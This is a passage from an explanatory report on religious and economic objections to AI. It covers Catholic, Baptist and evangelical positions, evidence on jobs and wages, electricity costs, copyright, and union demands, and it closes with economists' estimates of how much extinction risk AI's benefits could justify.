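The bishops also approved new investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions use too. Their conference will not invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, and it will encourage companies to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. Depending on how strictly the bishops apply the rule, it might exclude most large AI developers or almost none. Catholic hospitals may give the Church more practical influence, since they treat more than one in seven American patients each day and can decide what an AI is allowed to do there.

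Leo also told the October meeting that many of the right ethical principles are already known, and that perhaps the most urgent need is for international institutions able to put them into practice, with common standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. He has been open to working with AI companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch, and in the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) the Pope accepted Olah's invitation to work together. Church leaders had been meeting executives from firms such as Google for nearly a decade, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). These contacts allow the Church to present its views to the companies, but they also let the companies associate themselves with its moral authority.

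Other religions have joined the Vatican in some of this work. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in 2020 with signatories including Microsoft and IBM. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in 2023, and Buddhist leaders were among those who signed at Hiroshima in 2024. Nearly any secular ethicist would accept its principles, such as transparency, inclusion and impartiality. That made it easier for people of different faiths to sign, but it also means one can learn little from their signatures about what is distinctive in their views of AI.

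### Evangelicals and the end times

Southern Baptists began issuing statements on AI well before ChatGPT. In 2019 their policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), published a set of evangelical principles on AI. According to the ERLC, more than 70 leaders signed them. Christianity Today (2019) describes the principles' 12 articles as pairs of affirmations and denials, most of them based on the belief that God gave humans a special role by making them in his image.

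In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution stating that people's worth comes from being made in God's image, not from what they do. It calls for meeting AI with "eschatological hope" (confidence in how God will bring history to its end) "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Another passage, quoted in Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, says that the power to create life belongs to God alone but that the new tools offer "unprecedented opportunities".

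Such resolutions don't bind individual Baptists or their churches, but a former head of the commission writes in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that they show where Southern Baptists agree at a given time. The resolution comes very close to *Antiqua et Nova* on human worth, though the two churches have long disagreed about much else, including the papacy and baptism.

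Some evangelicals have also warned about losing control of AI. In May 2025 the pastors Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted the United States to quickly develop AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Their objection, unlike an objection to idolatry, would largely disappear if engineers found a reliable way to control such machines.

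Some preachers connect AI with biblical prophecy. In the Wall Street Journal's *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation, argued that AI has a place in the end times and warned that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that questions from his congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon, and that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not seen as much anxiety about anything else, including war and the economy.

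Revelation 13:15, in which a beast's image receives breath and speaks, is the easiest passage to connect with AI. The Vatican departments also refer to the verse when they discuss talking machines, but as a warning about idols, not as a forecast. Christians have long identified new inventions and rulers with the figures in Revelation, and they have so far been wrong about when the prophecy would be fulfilled. Those errors are a reason to doubt any particular identification, but they need not discourage someone who expects the prophecy to come true eventually.

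Hutchinson's account also shows how religious and scientific fears can reinforce each other. When experts predict doom, he said, people conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. A warning from Yudkowsky or Hinton could therefore strengthen a belief that neither of them holds. One small church doesn't show how common this is, and surveys are a better guide.

Belief in prophecy can also lead to different political choices. Believers who think God has already decided how history ends may see little point in lobbying Congress about AI, but they might still refuse to use it, or campaign against a nearby data center, as a matter of obedience. *Image and Artifact* describes churches where some members welcome AI as a gift, some dread it as a sign of judgment, and many don't know what to think. Leo insists that AI's future depends on human choices, which leaves little room for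 fatalism.

### If AI were safe and everyone shared the gains

If engineers solved alignment and governments shared AI's profits fairly, some religious objections would lose most of their force, but others might get stronger.

| Objection | What would remain |
|---|---|
| AI becomes an idol | All of it. A machine that was wise, reliable and generous might tempt more people to rely on it as they would on God. |
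| AI obscures what is special about humans | Most of it. People could still come to judge themselves by what machines do better. |
| AI replaces real relationships | Most of it. Safer products might deceive and manipulate people less, but their affection would still be simulated. |
| AI wrongs workers | Part of it. Sharing the gains would deal with poverty but would not replace what people get from work. |
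| AI belongs to the end times | It depends on the believer. Some would be reassured, and others would see worldwide peace and plenty as the deception they had expected. |

Ordinary politics can do most to address the objection about workers, which secular critics share. The other objections are partly about what makes a good life. AI companies can respond to some of them, for instance by designing chatbots that don't pretend to be human. But no safety test could persuade a Sikh that an artificial image of a guru is acceptable, or a Catholic that a program can love.

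How much religious opposition can slow AI down depends partly on what it targets. Objections to particular uses, such as AI priests or AI companions, restrict deployment more than development, and some restrict it only among believers, such as workers who ask an employer to excuse them from using AI. Leo's wish for a slower pace and the pastors' opposition to uncontrollable machines would affect development itself.

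### Religious arguments for AI

The main religious argument for AI is that invention is part of what God made people to do. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* opens with the biblical command to "till" and "keep" the earth and describes science and technology as human collaboration with God in perfecting creation. It quotes the Book of Sirach, in which God gives people skill so that their works will glorify him. Its closing paragraphs call technological progress part of God's plan for creation. On this view, an engineer who builds a useful AI is doing something good in itself and is not overstepping the proper human role.

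The duty to heal the sick makes the case more urgent. *Antiqua et Nova* takes the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, as the model for medicine. If Amodei is even partly right about what AI could do for health, a Christian has a strong reason to want it soon. Andreessen makes a similar argument on secular grounds, saying that delay will cause deaths. But the Samaritan helps a person he has met, at his own expense, so the parable gives less guidance on a gamble that might save millions of strangers and might also harm everyone.

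Baptists tend to treat AI as a tool. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence*, Jason Thacker of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission says that Scripture never condemns a tool as evil, only the people who misuse it. The commission's policy brief, *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity*, likewise says that people can use technology for good or evil.

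The Vatican departments agree that AI can serve either purpose but deny that technology is neutral. They argue that products reflect the outlook of those who design, own and regulate them, and can change what users value. If AI is only a tool, churches should mostly teach their members to use it well. But if a companion app's design encourages people to prefer easy, one-sided relationships, users' good intentions may not be enough, and churches have a reason to press for changes to the product. The Vatican seems to have the better argument about such apps, because companies choose how a chatbot talks and how much it does to keep a user's attention. Thacker's point still holds for AI in general, since people can design a different chatbot.

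Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, instead uses the fear of the end times to argue against those who want to restrain AI. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, might take power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI, and offering a world government that would halt dangerous science and keep everyone safe. Thiel connects this with Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which destruction comes just as people are speaking of "peace and safety".

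Thiel's argument can also be made without belief in the Antichrist. Frightened people accept controls they would otherwise refuse. Controls on AI work poorly unless they cover the whole world, because developers can move. A power strong enough to enforce them everywhere would have no rivals, and its opponents would have nowhere to go, so it might never lose control. A permanent tyranny could be an existential risk in Bostrom's wider sense. In that case, Thiel is weighing one existential risk against another, and it would be unfair to dismiss him as careless about catastrophe.

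The weakest step in the argument is from worldwide rules to a world government. Countries agreed by treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they kept their own governments. Controlling AI would be harder, since computing hardware is useful for almost everything and the temptation to cheat would be greater. It might need intrusive inspections, and Thiel is right that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. That is a reason to limit what inspectors may do and to give people a way to challenge them. Leo asked for something close to this in October, when he called for independent oversight and decisions that people can contest.

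Thiel also says little about the tyranny that AI itself could make possible. Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist would make good use of the military and surveillance technology in which Thiel invests. Kulveit and colleagues fear a future in which governments no longer rely on people. Such a government could be just as hard to remove if it came to power by promising to stop AI as if it had promised to win the race to build it.

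## Economic objections to AI

Many people who have no religious objection to AI expect it to make them poorer. They complain that it will take jobs or lower wages, that its owners will keep the gains, that data centers raise other people's electricity bills, and that companies built their models using creative work without paying for it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these complaints than for others.

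### How automation can lower wages

Since 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed a model in which all production consists of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to the boss. Each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a task, demand for labor falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect.

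Two other effects raise demand for labor. Automation cuts costs, so businesses and customers have more to spend, including on work that people still do (the productivity effect). New technology also creates tasks, such as computer programming, that people do better than machines, at least at first (the reinstatement effect).

In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they perform. Average pay is therefore output times that share, divided by the number of workers. Suppose 100 workers and some machines produce $10 million a year, and the workers do 60% of the tasks. Automation then cuts their share of tasks to 50%.

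| | Output | Workers' share | Pay per worker | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10 million | 60% | $60,000 | $4 million |
| Output rises 10% | $11 million | 50% | $55,000 | $5.5 million |
| Output rises 30% | $13 million | 50% | $65,000 | $6.5 million |
| Output rises 10%, and new tasks restore part of the workers' share | $11 million | 56% | $61,600 | $4.84 million |

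In the second row, the economy grows but pay falls by about 8%. Output would have to rise by 20% to keep pay from falling. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technology", is therefore worse for wages than automation that does the same tasks much more cheaply.

In the example, everyone stays employed and pay adjusts. Real employers often keep pay the same and hire fewer people. Averages also hide individual losses, since a bookkeeper whose tasks are all automated gains nothing from higher pay for nurses.

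### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first released in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

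From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

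Employers reduced the number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them, since those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often. Base pay did not follow the same pattern, so there is little evidence so far for the fear that AI is lowering wages.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked how people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell where users mostly hand whole tasks to the AI, but showed no such pattern where they mostly use it as an aid. The task model predicts this difference, which a general slump in hiring can hardly explain. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a note published in February, answers the common objection that rising interest rates caused the fall. In the August data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap between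 the most and least exposed groups almost unchanged at about 18 percentage points.

Education is a more serious problem for them. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI, or AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap in jobs that require no degree is some evidence that AI is the cause. But exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the three economists describe their results without claiming to have shown what AI caused.

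### Why other studies find little

The same payroll records show no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official earnings records. Their 2025 paper reported no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, though the records stopped in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

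*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the newest American test. It uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, because new graduates are most likely to be out of work in summer. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had feared that year's graduates would have the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

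These results can all be right. Most of the disagreement comes from what each study measures:

- A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a store manager is missing from the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. Neither is one who stayed in school.
- Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in 2026. A gap that had been widening for three years would already be partly present in the earlier summers they used for comparison.
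- A household survey contains few recent graduates, so a modest effect could escape it.
- ADP's records contain more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll sample, so a 21-point gap between exposed and other jobs amounts to about 12% of that age group's employment. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small is easy to miss in national figures, though it would be very noticeable to people looking for a first job.

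Surveys of workers also miss some of AI's effects, because nobody can report losing a job that an employer decided not to advertise. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI. Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, so the exact ratio of jobs lost to jobs found means little. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (Gaines, NPR, 2026) describes new graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding work and economists who are much less sure.

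AI has therefore not yet caused mass unemployment, at least in the United States, but it is plausibly making entry-level jobs scarcer in some fields. The evidence for that scarcity got somewhat stronger between 2025 and 2026.

### Whether this time is different

People have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, but employment has kept growing, in large part because new tasks have appeared. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit the generality of human abilities. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts or drive a train, so the people it displaced, or at least their children, could find other work.

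To break this pattern, AI would have to take over new tasks about as fast as they appear. Advanced AI, as this report uses the term, might do that for intellectual work. Automating physical work would also require capable, cheap robots.

Even if AI were better than people at everything, a limited supply of computers would go to the tasks where AI was worth most, leaving other work for people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It is a good argument that some jobs would remain, but it doesn't show that they would pay enough to live on. If $2 of computing could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, an employer would have no reason to pay a person more than $2 for it.

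Finally, customers would have to accept machines in place of people. They might keep paying for human nurses, athletes, priests and musicians however good the machines became, and in a rich society this demand could employ a great many people.

None of these conditions holds across the economy in 2026, so the history of automation is still a fair guide to the next few years. It would be much less useful in a world with cheap superintelligence, because no earlier machine could learn the replacement jobs too. Christopher Olah of the AI company Anthropic warned at the launch of the Pope's encyclical that AI might displace labor "at a very large scale", and said that supporting the people displaced would then be a moral imperative, OSV News reported.

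### Who would own the gains

In the numerical example, the owners' income rose by $1.5 million while the workers' fell by $500,000. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, and workers can press for higher wages because employers lose something when workers leave. Workers whose labor is no longer needed lose this bargaining power as well as their pay. This is the economic part of the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

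Competition can force owners to pass the savings from their machines on to customers through lower prices, so they don't automatically keep the gains. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. AI companies that undercut one another might also keep a small share. But the gains could then go to whoever owned something still scarce, such as chips, land or power plants, and lower prices are of limited use to people with no income.

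People who expect wages to shrink have proposed replacing the lost income through cash from the government, a public stake in AI companies, or taxes on capital.

Cash payments are the simplest way to support people who lose work to AI. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. In results published from 2024, recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group, so the money didn't make people stop working. But it supplemented the incomes of people who mostly had jobs or could find them, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen in a country where the payment is the main income. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national income, and would give each of them $12,000 a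 year, far less than a typical full-time wage.

Alaska has the longest experience with a public stake. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between one and two thousand dollars in recent years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. Since 2016, the state's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would have given, to cover other spending. Politicians could be tempted to do the same with a national fund.

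If AI companies made $1 trillion a year in profits and the public owned 10% of them, each American would get about $300 a year. For people to live on these payments, the public stake would have to be much larger, or the companies far more profitable than any in history. A public stake would also give the government a financial interest in rapid deployment, which would be a conflict of interest if the government also had to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

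An older idea is to spread private ownership. Leo XIII wanted governments to "induce as many as possible of the people to become owners", and his teaching encouraged cooperatives (Fortune, 2026). Private ownership protects people better against a stingy government, since they hold the property themselves. But those who own little would need someone to give or lend them their first shares, and the poorest would be under the most pressure to sell.

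Taxes on capital could pay for cash or for shares. In the example, taxing away a third of the owners' extra income would fully compensate the workers and leave the owners $1 million better off. The United States also has room to raise such taxes. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that it taxed labor at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%, a gap that encourages firms to automate even when a machine is no better than a person. The usual objection is that capital can move. If a country taxes data centers heavily, companies may build them elsewhere, although a tax on profits from sales inside the country is harder to escape.

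Governments could afford these payments if AI makes the economy much richer. It is less certain that they would keep paying once most voters had lost their power to strike, which is a reason to set up the payments early.

### When income is not enough

Even generous payments might not replace everything people valued in their jobs. At a Labor Day Mass in September 2026, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington asked whether meaningful work would remain (Olea, 2026). Catholic teaching treats work as more than a source of money, and there is experimental support for that view.

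In a study published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without working, and a third got neither. Work improved people's mental well-being substantially more than the money alone did. Of those who had been working, 66% were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

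Refugee camps are an extreme setting, because the residents have little else to do. A laid-off accountant in Ohio might have a family, a choir and a garden. Pensioners are also often happy without jobs, although they chose to stop working or always expected to, and others respect them for the work they did. The experiment gives good reason to think that cash alone would leave many people worse off, but it doesn't show that they need a job in the market economy rather than something else useful to do that other people count on.

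### Data centers and electricity bills

Whether data centers raise other people's electricity bills depends on two effects that work against each other.

An electric utility spreads its large fixed costs, such as power lines, over all the electricity it sells. If those costs are $100 million a year and it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, they add 10 cents to the price of each one. A data center that raises sales by a quarter would lower that to 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines and plants to serve the data center, the charge rises to 12 cents for everyone, unless the data center pays for them itself. Heavy demand can also raise the price that generators charge all buyers.

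In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Ryan Wiser, compared electricity prices across American states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less where demand grew more, which is consistent with fixed costs being shared more widely. Wildfires, storms, aging equipment and fuel prices explained much of the increase in other states.

Demand from data centers has added billions of dollars to electricity costs, according to Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for one year to $14.7 billion for the next, which began in June 2025. The monitor recalculated the auction without data centers and found that existing and forecast data centers accounted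 for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion. That is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay a good part of it.

The method probably attributes too much of the price increase to data centers. When supply is tight, a small change in demand has a large effect on the price, so removing any other customer of the same size would have saved about as much. Some of the demand was also projected for data centers that had not been built and might never be. Still, data centers were the main source of rapid growth in demand, so it is reasonable to attribute much of the increase to them.

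The Berkeley comparison could easily miss this effect because its data ended before the expensive auction year began and because a PJM auction spreads costs across state lines. A family in New Jersey may therefore pay more because of data centers in Virginia. The complaint is well founded in PJM's region but much weaker as a general claim about the United States up to 2024.

The complaint about electricity bills is also the easiest of the four to fix. In 2025 Ohio regulators ordered large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Such rules protect other customers from paying for power lines that a data center turns out not to need. They don't lower prices in regional power auctions. That would take new power plants or data centers that switch off when the grid is short of power.

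### Creators' unpaid work

AI companies trained their models on enormous numbers of books, articles, pictures and songs, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. The models can now produce text and images that compete with those people's work. Many creators regard this as theft followed by unfair competition.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which got final court approval in July 2026. It covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. The settlement concerned Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies, though people often take it as a price for training AI on books. The judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought and scanned every book could have trained the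 same model without owing the authors anything more.

Other judges may disagree. Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta the same month but said that such copying would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for human ones. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the case summaries of the legal publisher Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it left open whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted work. The combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. European Union law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, so the burden is on creators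 to object.

Defenders of the companies point out that human writers also learn from books without paying the authors each time they use what they learned. This is a fair reply to the claim that learning from a book is itself theft, but a weaker one to Chhabria's point about the market, because no human reader can turn a library into millions of competing books.

Even a clear legal win might bring individual creators little money. A developer can refuse to pay much for any one novel because the model would be almost the same without it, although the model could not exist without novels in general. Each creator is in the position of a single worker facing a large employer, and the traditional answer is collective bargaining. The chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood performers' union, says in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* that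 every contract the union has negotiated includes provisions on AI, among them "informed consent and fair compensation" for digital copies of performers. Most novelists and illustrators work for themselves and have no such contract.

### What unions ask for

American unions mostly want a say over AI and don't ask for a ban. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, launched what SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI* calls the labor movement's first comprehensive effort to set principles for AI at work. The eight principles in AFL-CIO's *Introduction* cover much more than layoffs. Unions want to:

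- bargain over new technology before employers introduce it
- get advance notice of job cuts, with income support and retraining for those affected
- have a person review automated decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and firing, and let workers appeal them
- require workers' consent before employers collect data about them
- require creators' consent, and payment, before companies train AI on their work
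- take part in publicly funded AI research
- make AI companies and employers legally liable for harm.

Several economic objections to AI concern how people are treated while they still have jobs. In *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, the writer and organizer Hayes (2026) argues that employers use AI far more often to watch, control and devalue workers than to replace them. This objection does not depend on AI being very capable or improving quickly.

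In May 2026 the AFL-CIO and its allies asked Congress for national worker protections that would leave states free to go further. The Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about existential risk, later signed their letter, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). This suggests that people who disagree about which danger matters most can want some of the same laws.

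The unions' alliance with the Catholic Church became more visible in September 2026, at a meeting in Rome of church, union and business leaders from the Americas. At a Vatican press conference on September 11, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, complained of chief executives who "want to play God", according to the headline of McLellan's *At Vatican conference, labor leader critiques AI execs*. O'Connell's *AFL-CIO president* (2026) reports that Shuler also said Leo XIV's encyclical could have come from the trade union movement.

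The joint demands were moderate. *Sindicatos e bispos exigem voz dos trabalhadores na implementação da IA* (Idakwo, 2026) reports that the speakers called for collective bargaining, negotiated transitions and human oversight. The union leader Gerardo Martínez said workers should not resist innovation but could not let an algorithm alone decide their jobs, pay and rights. Bishop Daniel Flores supported them with the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, that the people closest to a problem should have a part in solving it. The next day, Leo XIV (*Participants at the ‘Fratelli tutti’*, 2026) told the meeting that the decisive question was what kind of humanity people wanted to build, and what place each person would have in it. In November, the Catholic bishops of the European Union made a similar appeal in a paper calling for a more human-centered EU labor policy (COMECE, 2026).

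These demands fit some of the evidence badly. If AI's main effect so far is that employers hire fewer beginners, advance notice of layoffs won't help people who were never hired. Unions bargain for existing workers, and may even protect them at the expense of applicants. The AFL-CIO's call for registered apprenticeships is more useful, since an apprenticeship is a way into a job. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most would depend on new laws to get these protections.

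Shuler cites electricity as a precedent. It was dangerous in its early days, when companies were racing to profit from it, and she credits organized workers with getting it installed safely. But those workers had leverage because the power companies needed them to put up the lines. Unions have similar leverage over AI while employers still need people to make it work, and a contract or law they win now may be easier to defend later than a new one would be to win.

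## How much risk the benefits could justify

If Andreessen is right that delaying AI causes deaths, those deaths still have to be weighed against the chance that AI kills everybody. Several economists and philosophers have tried to estimate how high that chance could be before it outweighed the benefits. Their answers range from almost zero to 97%. They differ mostly because they count different benefits and include different people's lives, so learning more about AI would not remove the disagreement.

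The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the basic calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He starts from a common American estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. The average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

### A worked example

This illustration is simpler than Jones's own models. Set present consumption to 1. Suppose AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 10, but with a one-time probability *d* of killing everyone immediately. Economists use the word "utility" for a number that stands for how good a year of life is, with death counting as zero. The gamble breaks even when

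(1 − *d*) × utility with AI = utility without AI.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption (*c*) stops improving people's lives. Two formulas both make a year of life worth six times present consumption:

- **6 + ln *c*.** Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Ten times the consumption raises utility from 6 to 8.3, so the gamble breaks even at a risk of about 28%.
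- **7 − 1/*c*.** Utility can approach 7 but never reach it. Ten times the consumption raises it only from 6 to 6.9, and the break-even risk is about 13%.

| What AI brings | Break-even risk with 6 + ln *c* | Break-even risk with 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the consumption | 28% | 13% |
| Unlimited consumption | Anything short of certain death | 14% |
| Twice the remaining life, no extra consumption | 50% | 50% |
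| Ten times the consumption and twice the remaining life | 64% | 57% |

With the second formula, doubling people's remaining years justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does, because an extra year is as good as the years people already have, while a fourth television adds very little. The benefit of longer life and the risk can also both be counted in deaths. As Jones (2025) put it in his slides, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." If AI prevents more deaths than it is expected to cause, people are better off even without any gain in wealth.

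Accepting a 57% chance of death still seems reckless, and a weakness of the example is that it values a second forty years of life as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Anyone who would refuse that bet should accept much less risk than the figure in the bottom row of the table.

### Jones's own results

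In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. A year of life starts out worth six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer. With the logarithmic formula it rises slowly, so they should use AI for 40 years, after which consumption would be 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction would be about 33%. With the formula 7 − 1/*c* it rises faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%.

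If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to five, which is below six, so people should never start using AI. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, but with the logarithmic formula, the choice between them determines whether people should use AI for 40 years or never.

In his second model, the risk occurs only once, at the start, and the alternative to AI is an economy that grows by 2% a year. The model also allows for AI halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

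| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (very close to the logarithmic formula) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (7 − 1/*c*) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% is half the 14% in the worked example because ordinary growth would eventually bring people much of the same wealth without AI. On Jones's assumptions, this halves the gain from taking the risk.

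Jones finds it unappealing that the logarithmic formula would justify almost any risk for unlimited wealth, and many economists prefer versions in which the value of extra wealth declines faster. Under those versions, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances. A forecast like Amodei's, of a century's worth of progress in biology, therefore matters most, and a promise of very fast economic growth adds little to the case.

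### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. He compares the danger with Covid, which killed roughly 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

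Jones then supposes that the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best level averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude future generations. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

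Jones's assumptions don't seem to support spending on that scale. By his numbers, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. He appears to count ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates the cost.

Spending 1% of GDP on safety for a year would cost about $850 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by even one in ten thousand. Nobody knows how to measure whether a safety program has achieved that, but the reduction required is small. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion, and Jones told Gilson (2026) in a Stanford interview that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

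### The lives of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he reaches much higher figures than Jones. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient who will soon die without it, since everyone now alive will die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 a day. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

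In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 years of life. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is 97%.

That number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI allowed people to live to 150, as Amodei hopes, someone in their early thirties would have almost 120 years left, and the break-even risk would be about two thirds. If AI added only 20 years of life, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the break-even risk at 33%.

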